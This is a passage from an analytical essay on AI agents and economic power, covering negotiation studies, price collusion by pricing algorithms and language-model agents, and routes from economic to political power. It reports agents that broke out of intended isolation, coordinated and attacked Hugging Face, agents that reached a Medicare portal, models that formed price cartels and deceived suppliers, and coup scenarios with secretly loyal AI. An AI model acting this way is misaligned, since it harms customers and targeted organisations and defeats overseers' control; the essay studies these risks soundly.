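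Wealth affects consumer bargains in the same way. In another of Krier's examples, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a private party has to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. If 10,000 people each accepted $50, closing the beach would cost $500,000, or 0.05% of a $1 billion fortune. Everyone would have agreed, but the billionaire could still get the beach whenever he liked. Krier responds that agents should bargain with money over matters such as delivery routes and use equal votes for fundamental community decisions. That protects the beach only if someone has already decided that closing it requires a vote.

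Buyers can face the opposite problem when they need everyone's consent. If a developer needs 100 homeowners to agree, the last one can demand a very high price. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it price. He argues that owners do best to enter their true minimum, because everyone gets the same payment and exaggerating can only make the deal fail.

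This is true for most owners but not for the one who wants the most. If 99 owners would accept $5,000 and one needs $8,000, the common payment has to be $8,000. If that owner guesses that the developer can afford $10,000 each, they can enter $10,000 instead and make an extra $2,000. Krier would also charge people a regular tax on the price they claim. At 1% a year, the tax would stop absurd demands, because a $10 million claim would cost its owner $100,000 annually. It wouldn't stop modest ones, because adding $2,000 to a claim would cost only $20 a year.

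Agents can also miss deals that would suit both sides. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a writer's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a customer's agent that leaves after two. They never agree, although a person might have noticed that a deal was close.

### Agents of unequal strength

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides have equally good agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when they don't. It defines agentic inequality as differences in power, opportunity and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents or from differences in the agents themselves. Some people will have no agent. Others will have one that reasons less well, works more slowly, fails more often or can't use the right tools and databases. A large company can also run thousands of agents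 in parallel, while a household may be able to afford only one.

These differences add to one another. In a dispute, a tenant's one cheap agent might have to answer claims from a landlord's fifty expensive ones, which can search a private database of past cases. Two people with the same agent may also get different results because one is better at explaining what she wants.

Sharp and colleagues think agents could reduce inequality too. A public agent could find the benefits a poor family is entitled to and fill in the forms, which richer families can already pay someone to do. Cheap agents could also help a small company do work that once required a large staff. The overall effect depends on whether ordinary people's agents improve enough to catch up with the experts rich people already employ, or whether rich people's agents improve just as fast.

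### Strong agents against weak ones

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle over real cars, electronics and homes. Both agents were given the retail price. The buyer's agent was also given its user's budget, and the seller's agent an estimate of the wholesale cost. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, on 50 products and at five budget levels. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

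The study measured the cost of a weak agent using 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing of models compared. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, the average price was about $1.42 million, so the results must mostly reflect home sales. Buyers who used a weaker model against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers who did so received 7% to 14% less. A seller whose costs were 80% of the normal price would lose 70% of its profit by selling for 14% less.

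The weaker models also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that can run on cheap hardware, went over its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. Many of these faults may have disappeared from newer models. The experiment used simple instructions and simulated customers, so it is better evidence that people can lose money by using a weaker agent than of how much they would lose in real shops.

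Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a more realistic test among the company's employees. In December 2025, 69 volunteers told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Each got an agent and a $100 budget, and nobody could intervene after trading began. In the market whose deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

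Anthropic ran four versions of the market in all. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. The effect on buyers was much larger than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because second-hand goods have no list price to limit the haggling.

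The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This difference could easily be chance, but a sample this small could also have missed a real preference. The volunteers were Anthropic employees trading small items with colleagues, and which deals took place wasn't random, so the price effects may be overstated.

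If people can't tell that their agent is weak, they won't switch to a better one, and competition between providers will do less to close the gap. A household could compare its agent's results with those of similar households, but only if somebody collected the prices. The same comparison would help expose a provider that favoured sellers who paid it.

Newer research suggests that the more capable model doesn't always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied agents bargaining over supply contracts. A model's developer was a better predictor of who gained than its capability. How patient the agents were instructed to be had the largest influence on how they divided the gains, accounting for 90% of the variation the study could explain.

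Households with cheap agents could benefit, since anyone can instruct an agent to be patient, but the best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling. A company that negotiates a million contracts a year can test every setting, which a household buying one insurance policy can't do. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales. That trial tested aggression rather than patience, and neither experiment shows how much good instructions could make up for a weaker model.

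### When a better agent keeps paying

A household buying insurance loses little by using a slightly weaker agent. Sharp and colleagues expect falling costs and such diminishing returns to make "good enough" agents widely available. Negotiating skill matters even less in shops with fixed prices.

In contests such as lawsuits, a weaker agent costs its user more. In a simple model, a side that puts in effort a against an opponent's b wins with probability

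a/(a + b)

Making agents cheaper for both sides of a dispute won't close the gap between them. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, a tenant who spends $1,000 on agents against a landlord who spends $9,000 has a 10% chance. If agents become ten times as productive, both efforts grow tenfold and the tenant's chance is still 10%. Real courts also look at the facts, so a tenant with an obvious case doesn't need to match the landlord's spending. A tenant who previously had no help may also gain a lot from a basic agent.

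A trader can turn a tiny advantage into a large one by repeating it. An agent that gains 0.1% on each trade and reinvests everything would multiply its money about 2.7 times in 1,000 trades, at least until its orders became large enough to move prices. Tomašev and colleagues expect personal agents to negotiate more and more frequently in a similar way, which could widen the gap between people with good and bad agents.

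In lobbying, the number of agents matters as well as their quality. Sharp and colleagues warn that rich organisations could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations. If a regulator counted submissions, the four firms could send more than the million households. The regulator could avoid this by counting verified people instead, though the firms' agents might still write more persuasive arguments.

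People with more at stake also have more reason to buy a better agent. An agent that costs $1,000 a year and gets prices 2% lower would save a household $400 on $20,000 of negotiable spending and a company $4 million on $200 million, so only the company would buy it. Three households could share the cost, and they could exclude anyone who didn't pay, so free-riding would be a smaller problem than in a political campaign. But the provider might forbid sharing to protect its sales.

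### Agents and budgets for everyone

Governments could give everybody a basic agent. Krier suggests vouchers, like those Sweden uses for schools, with generous support for legal help and healthcare choices but none for parking disputes. He expects the cost of agents to fall quickly and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison works for finding cheap insurance but not for a lawsuit, where agents, unlike phones, compete against each other.

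Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea called universal basic agency, which would entitle every citizen to a certain level of help from AI agents. They leave open whether the state should run an agent itself or subsidise private ones. If the state chose a single private provider, it could make that company harder to replace and so concentrate power at another layer of the economy.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid in auctions for shared resources, such as computing power, datasets and priority when many people want the same service. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division of resources fair if it passed an "envy test", meaning that nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

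For example, a student and a small bakery might each receive 100 credits. The student's agent pays 60 for computing time in the evening, and the bakery's agent pays 60 for a database of local prices. Both have 40 credits left, so if each prefers its own purchase to the other's, neither envies the other. The bakery's owner might have far more money than the student, but that wouldn't help her in this auction.

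A better agent would still give its owner an advantage. If the student's agent waited until demand was low and got the same computing time for 30 credits, the student would have 70 left, and the bakery's owner might prefer that result to her own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that capable agents may bid more effectively or get more out of what they buy. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to make their preferences count.

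The designers would also have to decide whether people could exchange credits for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues want rules to stop such exchanges from defeating the currency's purpose. Without restrictions, a family that couldn't pay its rent might sell its 100 credits on the first day, and a rich buyer could collect the credits of thousands of families. A ban would keep the budgets more equal but would stop the family from using its share for what it needed most. Even if the auctions worked well, equal credits would buy only what was in the shared pool, so the landlord would still own the family's building.

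## Collusion among agents and the speed of government

Agents that could unite a million households against a harmful rule could also help four insurers keep their prices high. If each insurer's agent watches the others' prices and matches every cut within seconds, a cut wins few customers, so insurers have little reason to make one. A competition authority might need years to prove wrongdoing, so governments may be too slow to keep an economy run by agents competitive.

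### Three claims about collusion

Warnings about collusion often mix three claims, which need different evidence.

- Agents collude for their owners: two insurers tell their agents to fix prices together, much as two managers might do over lunch.
- Agents collude without being told to: each insurer asks only for the highest profit, and both agents arrive at high prices.
- Agents coordinate against everyone: they pursue something that neither their owners nor the public want.

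Price collusion by agents makes their owners richer at customers' expense, whether or not anyone ordered it, so it could contribute to an oligarchy. Agents that coordinated against everyone would take power from their owners too, which is closer to gradual disempowerment. Evidence of one kind of coordination is weak evidence of the other. For example, two agents that keep petrol prices high for two chains are still serving the chains' interests.

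### The repeated pricing game

Tacit collusion occurs when firms keep prices high by responding to one another, without any agreement. In the standard model, N firms make the same product at the same cost, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If the firms set prices only once, each wants to undercut the others, and the price falls to cost. If they set prices repeatedly, each can follow the rule of charging the same high price until any firm undercuts it, then selling at cost forever.

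Let the firms' combined profit at the high price be 1 per round, so that each earns 1/N. A firm that cuts its price very slightly takes the whole 1 in that round and nothing afterwards. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of profit in the next round is worth today. Sticking to the high price is therefore worth

(1/N)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(N(1 − δ))

and this is at least as much as the 1 from cheating when

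δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

With 20 firms, collusion holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.95. If the firms change prices once a year and interest is 10%, compounded continuously, δ is 0.905 and collusion fails. A firm that cheats earns 20 years of its usual profit in one year and gives up future profits worth only about 9.5 years of it. If the firms change prices daily, δ is 0.9997 and collusion holds, because a firm that cheats earns 20 days of its usual profit in one day and gives up future profits worth about 3,650 days of it.

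This argument does not show that fast agents will raise prices, because its formula also allows collusion among much slower human managers. Under the formula, 20 firms can collude whenever they react to a price cut within about six months, which human managers with a weekly price list could always do. With daily price changes, the formula allows a cartel of 3,650 firms. Yet many markets with 20 sellers are competitive, so something other than slow reactions must be preventing collusion.

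The model shows that a high price could last, but not how firms would reach one. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) stress that the theory of repeated games allows both near-competitive and near-monopoly outcomes, and doesn't predict which will occur. Real firms have to settle on one price out of many without discussing it. They also have different costs, fail to notice each other's secret discounts and face new competitors.

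Buyers can also lengthen the rounds. If a hospital awards all its supplies in a single three-year contract, the winner earns three years of profit before its rivals can respond, however fast their agents are. At 10% interest, δ falls to 0.74, and collusion fails with four or more bidders. Agents that pool many households' purchases into one large contract could have the same effect.

### Pricing algorithms before language models

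Agents might still make collusion more common if they are better than managers at finding a high price and sticking to it. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and continually updates its estimate of each one's long-run profit. Their programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level even though they could not communicate. The result held when costs, demand and the number of firms varied, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

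The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. If the software had merely helped each station to read demand, a station should have gained even when its neighbour still set prices by hand. But stations chose whether to adopt the software, so the cause is uncertain.

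Programs like these face practical barriers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) mentions that they often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Bichler and colleagues trained seven standard learning algorithms in pairs for 10 million rounds, with each pair competing to sell identical goods. Of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended with prices near cost. Two copies of UCB, however, kept prices close to the maximum allowed.

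Pairs of pricing programs that could learn only from their own profits typically took 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 68 years to get there. The prices such programs charge along the way therefore matter more than the ones they finally reach, and those earlier prices can be high. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

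### Language models as sellers

A language model has already learned about price wars from its training text, so it doesn't need years of trial and error. Fish and colleagues (2025) gave models a history of recent prices, including the rival's, and had them choose one price per round. The models kept prices above the competitive level under each of several sets of instructions.

Keppo and colleagues asked whether such collusion would persist in markets where sellers differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and saw their own prices, sales and profits, but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

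| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

A household making purchases that would cost $10,000 in a competitive market would overpay by $2,200 with two patient sellers and by $300 with five. Under the simple formula, the patience threshold for five firms is only 0.8, which patient sellers easily meet. The five sellers still failed to keep prices up, so the obstacle was probably coordination rather than impatience.

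These failures to collude may not last, however. As sellers were added, collusion first took longer and then stopped appearing, but it might have appeared in a longer experiment. Keppo and colleagues' pairs of one language model and one Q-learning program had not settled on high prices after 1,000 rounds, but shops that reprice hourly would complete 1,000 rounds in six weeks.

How a company connects the model to its shop also matters. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in a market for identical goods, where collusion should be hardest. In the first, the model received the full list of recent prices and chose a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high. In the second, the model received only a summary. Every 25 rounds it gave each possible price a probability, and software used those probabilities to draw the actual prices. With two of these agents, prices drifted down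 towards cost, because each failed attempt at a high price made the next attempt less likely.

When the researchers mixed different set-ups, one agent sometimes posted a very high price and the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. Both agents could keep their prices above cost, but because those prices kept changing, an investigator looking for matching prices would have missed this pattern.

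Reading an agent's written reasoning isn't enough to establish whether it is colluding, either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that the model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour in structure still kept prices above the competitive level.

Harmful coordination can also arise between a platform and its sellers, rather than between competing sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, without having to contact each other. If agents tend to take the first offer they see, a platform might learn to list a $110 kettle above an identical one for $100 because the more expensive one brings in more commission. The seller might learn that it can charge $110 as long as it pays for the top place.

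### Shops run by models

The agents in these experiments could do little except set prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run a whole business. In its main test, a model gets $500 to run a vending-machine business and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in the Arena, and the price of bottled water rose to $3, as Futurism reported. Opus 4.8, released in May, still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models did, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap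 that large about one time in ten.

Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This may be more worrying for the distribution of power than a cartel, because cartel members remain separate firms that can stop cooperating, while a firm that relies on its rival for stock has lost much of its independence.

Colluding agents do sometimes break their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later Arena test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke price agreements 11 times, GPT-5.6 Sol twice and Kimi K3 once. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in four games, though all three deceived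 their suppliers. Four games is a small sample. Even if models formed a cartel in one game out of three, there would be no cartel in four games about a fifth of the time.

Andon's models were not instructed to form cartels, but they did so explicitly, by writing to each other. The sellers in the auction experiment reported in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* also exchanged messages, and one model wrote, "Avoid undercutting. Align for mutual gain." Messages make collusion easier to organise and to prove.

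Simulated vending machines support only limited conclusions. Andon estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, while the best model so far, GPT-6 Astra, averaged about $15,500. But AI agents have begun to run real businesses. Andon was Anthropic's partner in the AI-run office shop that Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, and within a year the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafés, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Keppo and colleagues say such businesses are too new to provide public data on a useful scale.

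### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

During an OpenAI test in July 2026, agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, gives the fullest outside account in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had contacted one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

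Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. The attack began on 11 July, about three days after the first message. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of the total while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. This pattern may fit Robert Michels's view that every organisation ends up with a small leadership.

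Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own result would have left this to others, so free-riding may be less of an obstacle among agents than economic theory suggests. But these agents had very similar tasks and goals. Agents that work for rival insurers have opposing goals, at least when they compete for the same customer. The incident is good evidence that large numbers of agents can organise against their developer's wishes, but much weaker evidence that agents with different owners would do so, or that they would seek lasting power.

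It also shows how far people can fall behind. Reading 70,000 messages at one every ten seconds would take a person about five working weeks. METR and its partner Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days in all, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They published their report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the period they studied. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

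The government can be even further behind. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, so at least ten weeks passed before officials knew there was anything to investigate. Between 10 and 40 days of that delay came after OpenAI's discovery, and a strict duty to report could have removed most of them. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the rest of the delay, because nobody had yet noticed the access.

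### Does speed bring power?

The argument that speed brings power is that agents act in seconds while governments take months, so whoever controls the best agents, or the agents themselves, can always change the situation before the law can respond. Tomašev and colleagues compare rapid negotiation between agents to high-frequency share trading, where automated systems react in fractions of a second. Many researchers think such systems caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe market collapse.

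The first half of the argument is true, but agents that trade quickly can't speed up everything else. A fund whose agents earned $1 billion in an afternoon would still need landowners willing to sell, officials who approved its building plans and a power company with spare electricity. Faster agents won't get a power station built much sooner. Banks can hold a large payment while they check it, and a government can block the fund at any of these points.

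Power that already runs through software can be used immediately. Amazon's block on Muse took effect at once, while its lawsuit against Perplexity was still going on more than a year after it began. Slow courts help whichever side can act first and leave the other to complain. That side is often the platform's owner, which would have this advantage even if its agents were no faster than anyone else's.

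Regulators can use agents too. An authority with a few people and a modest budget for compute could collect every insurer's quotes each hour and look for prices that didn't fall when costs did, which would once have taken hundreds of clerks. METR's investigators could hardly have worked without AI help, even though it was unreliable. But agents would speed up the search for evidence much more than the rest of the case, because the accused still have a right to read the charges, answer them and appeal. If a case takes one year to investigate and three to argue in court, cutting the investigation to a week saves only about a quarter of the time.

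How much the delay matters depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. If four insurers overcharge their customers by $100 million a year and a court makes them repay $500 million with interest after five years, the delay has done limited damage. In the meantime, the insurers' expectation of being caught protects customers. If the authority catches one such scheme in four, the penalty has to be at least four times the gain, or $2 billion, to make collusion unprofitable. If agents helped the authority catch half of these schemes, a penalty of $1 billion would be enough.

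Repayment doesn't help a competitor that has already gone bankrupt, and nobody can recall stolen medical records once copies have spread. In such cases the law has to act before the harm is complete. A start-up with three months of cash can't wait four months for a temporary order, as Amazon did for its injunction against Perplexity. Speed therefore adds to power mainly where an act is quick, hard to reverse and carried out through systems the actor already controls. These conditions cover much less than the whole economy, though they would cover more of it as it moved into software.

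### Trading halts, human checks and identification

Governments don't have to react quickly if they have set the rules in advance. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets in which agents trade with one another. Like those on stock exchanges, they would automatically stop trading when prices or volumes move in a way that could set off a chain of failures. A halt takes effect as fast as the agents trade and gives people time to find out what is happening.

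Halts work much better against a crash than against a cartel, because two sellers who steadily charge 22% too much would never trigger a halt. Forcing sellers to change their prices less often wouldn't help either, at least in the simple model. Firms would have to wait more than six months between price changes to break up a cartel of 20, and almost seven years to break up a cartel of two. Halts also do more harm outside finance, since a hospital may not be able to wait an hour for oxygen as investors usually can to sell a share.

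The paper also proposes that humans approve agents' decisions before they take effect in the real world. It acknowledges that a capable system might manipulate the people who do the checking, and that waiting for them could make a business uncompetitive. A sensible compromise would be to require approval for acts that are hard to undo, such as deleting a company's records, but not for acts like a purchase that the buyer can return within 30 days.

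Tomašev and colleagues also want every agent to carry a cryptographic identity, a digital credential that is very hard to forge and that links the agent to a legal owner. Investigators could then find out whose agent had proposed a minimum price, and a court would know whom to fine. This matters most for agents that would otherwise have no obvious owner, including any that might come to hold property in their own name.

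Knowing who owns two agents doesn't reveal whether they colluded, though. Identification can also do harm. A dominant shop can use it to turn away agents it dislikes, and sellers that recognise each other's agents can more easily tell who has undercut them. The same paper proposes a permanent record of agents' activity, which would help investigators but would also help a cartel if sellers could read it. In a study by Keppo and colleagues, sellers kept prices 22% too high when both had full data on past prices, but only 7% too high when one had less. Regulators should probably see such a record in full, and competitors should see it only after a long delay.

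### Pricing algorithms and the law

Competition law in the United States and the European Union has long banned agreements between firms to fix prices. If two insurers tell their agents to collude, they are breaking the law by a new means. Tacit collusion, in which each firm watches the other's public prices and decides for itself not to cut its own, is mostly lawful because a violation requires an agreement or some form of contact between the firms. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" for their own results because "collusion" has a specific legal meaning.

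Cartels like the ones in Andon's tests fall between these cases. If human managers had sent those emails, a prosecutor would have had good evidence of an agreement. A company whose agent sent them could reply that it had asked only for profit and never knew about the messages. In Perplexity's case the appeals court treated a shopping assistant as its user's tool. By analogy, a court might treat a shop's agent as the shop's tool and hold the shop responsible for what the agent writes. But the Perplexity ruling concerned a single word in an anti-hacking law, so it is a weak guide to how a court would rule on price-fixing.

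Keppo and colleagues quote a senior official at the US Department of Justice who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". The department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. This approach avoids the need to prove an algorithm's purpose. Keppo and colleagues say their results support it, but they took data away from only one seller, while a ban on sharing would take it away from all. A ban would also do little where prices are public, as in most online shops.

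Lawmakers could instead regulate how companies set up their pricing agents. Keppo and colleagues found that models respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so requiring such an instruction would be an easy step. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that checking the instructions and the model wouldn't be enough, because the same model can produce high or low prices depending on what data it receives and how often it acts. An authority could run a copy of a company's whole pricing system against copies of itself and its rivals' systems and see where prices settle. Companies would have reason to submit a version less prone to collusion than the one they use, so the authority would also need to compare the results with real prices.

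Other remedies change the market rather than the agents. Online platforms can show sellers who cut their prices to more customers, which makes undercutting more profitable, though researchers have mostly tested this against Q-learning programs. Authorities can also stop mergers that reduce the number of sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, going from five sellers to three raised the excess price from 3% to 36%, a far bigger effect than any difference between large and small models. If agents make it cheap to start a firm, new sellers could bring the excess price down, provided established sellers can't keep them out.

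## How economic power becomes political power

Competition laws protect an agent economy from oligarchy only if governments are willing to use them against rich companies. Wealth has always bought some political influence, but the rich and their governments have also had to share power because they needed other people to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. If agents take over these roles, most people could lose the informal power that came from being needed.

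### The argument from lost leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep governments and markets working for them. They can act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence without planning to, because a state whose people are ill and illiterate collects little tax and fights badly, which gives it a reason to build hospitals and schools. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

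Applied to the state, their argument has four premises.

- Rulers and owners have shared power because they needed workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
- AI systems will be able to replace these people.
- Rulers and owners who don't need people have less reason to share power with them.
- No other pressure, such as elections, will make up for the loss.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work and spending. A strike that stopped half of that activity for a year would cost the government $40 billion, so it would be better off accepting any demand that cost less. If only $8 billion came from those taxes, the same strike would cost $4 billion, and the government could refuse most of the demands it used to accept.

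Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* names this problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. In an early version of the essay, Drago compares AI that could do nearly all human work to coal or oil rather than to the plough. An oil well can make its owner rich with hardly any workers, instead of making workers more useful as a plough does. The concern is partly about inequality, but also that society as a whole would have weaker incentives to care about people, as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* puts it.

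### Being needed and having power

The first premise has good historical support. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on citizens for taxes and military service. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies that invested in schools and the rule of law to grow their economies, and both became democracies within two generations.

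Many people have been economically indispensable but powerless. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, peasants in much of the west gained their freedom, while landlords in the east eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. In Qatar today, foreigners make up the great majority of the workforce and the country could not function without them, but they cannot vote and the state can deport them.

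Being needed gives people power only if they can strike and stay united. That ability depends on unions, courts and laws as well as on the demand for labour. This offers some hope, since such institutions might outlast the conditions that produced them. But people could also lose their leverage while employers still needed them, if AI agents made it easy to replace the first thousand strikers.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

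A dictator needs people to carry out orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this need and let one person or a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

Suppose an order to cancel an election needs 100 officials and officers, each with a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the order succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient agents replace 90 of them, the probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real officials watch one another, so refusal and obedience both tend to spread, but the replacement still leaves fewer people who could stop the order.

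A developer could train agents to reject illegal orders, and they might do so more reliably than a frightened lieutenant would. But whoever controls the training chooses what the agents will refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve the public but is built to serve one person. They also worry that a few insiders could have sole access to systems with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion and hacking.

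*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power: subverting an existing army, building a private force of AI-controlled weapons, and winning office, then using AI to dismantle the checks on it. The clearest case of oligarchy would be a company's owners building a private force. An elected president who dismantled the checks would be closer to a dictator, unless the company that supplied the agents could switch them off.

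To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Whether using several providers reduces the risk depends on how the government divides the work. Suppose there are three providers, and each one's system has an independent 20% chance of a secret loyalty. If an attack needs all three systems, the chance that all are disloyal is 0.8%. But if any one system could carry out the attack alone, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 49%, compared with 20% for a single provider.

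### Oil states and Norway

Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as the closest existing example of what AI could do. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can spend the oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal.

Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait receive generous public services but have little say over who rules them, so the analogy doesn't imply that everyone ends up poor. If AI made countries much richer, they could more easily afford such generosity. Paying everyone $30,000 a year takes half of national income when average income is $60,000 per person, but only 5% when it is $600,000. But somebody who lives on such a payment has little to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues point out that using the state to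 redistribute AI's profits would give the state leverage over its citizens, replacing the leverage taxpayers once had over the state.

Norway is the standard counterexample. It found its first large oil field in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. By then all its adults had been able to vote for more than fifty years, and it had a professional civil service. It had claimed the resources under its seabed in 1963, before any oil company there was rich enough to resist. It now taxes oil profits at 78%, puts the state's oil income into a public fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year. In Venezuela the oil money came first. The country became a major oil exporter under a dictator in the 1920s and held competitive elections from 1958, but its governments dismantled that democracy after about forty years. These two cases suggest, but don't prove,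 that strong institutions need to come before the money.

The AI equivalent of what Norway did with oil would be to establish a public claim on the profits while voters still have leverage, along with courts and officials independent enough to enforce it. Governments are already later than Norway was, because the AI companies are already rich. These companies can also build their next data centre abroad, whereas an oil field cannot be moved.

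Norway's experience shows that good institutions can cope with large oil revenues. The hardest question is whether those institutions would survive if almost nobody's work mattered, and Norway hasn't faced that situation. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay tax on what they earn, so their government still needs them.

### Whether owners would pay to keep their customers

Owners may still need customers even after AI replaces their workers. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models an economy where a few "oligarchs" own the technology for mass production and hold all political power. People buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, starting with necessities, until their money runs out. At first the factories need skilled staff, who form a middle class that can afford more luxurious goods. AI then replaces these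 staff, and everyone is left with the same basic wage.

The oligarchs can respond by taxing their own profits to pay a basic income, or by blocking AI to keep the middle class in work. If they allow AI, the number of different goods each person can afford is

l / (p − τ(p − c))

where l is the basic wage, p the price of each good, c its production cost and τ the tax rate on profits. With a wage of $100, a price of $10 and a cost of $5, people can buy 10 goods if there is no tax. At a tax rate of one-third, they receive a basic income of $20 and can buy 12.

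If the maker of the twelfth good decides policy, she chooses a tax of one-third, because at any lower rate nobody can afford what she sells. She then earns $3.33 per customer after tax. If the state is too weak to collect more than 20% of profits, people can afford only 11 goods, and she prefers to block AI. The maker of a necessity would choose AI with no tax, since everyone buys necessities anyway.

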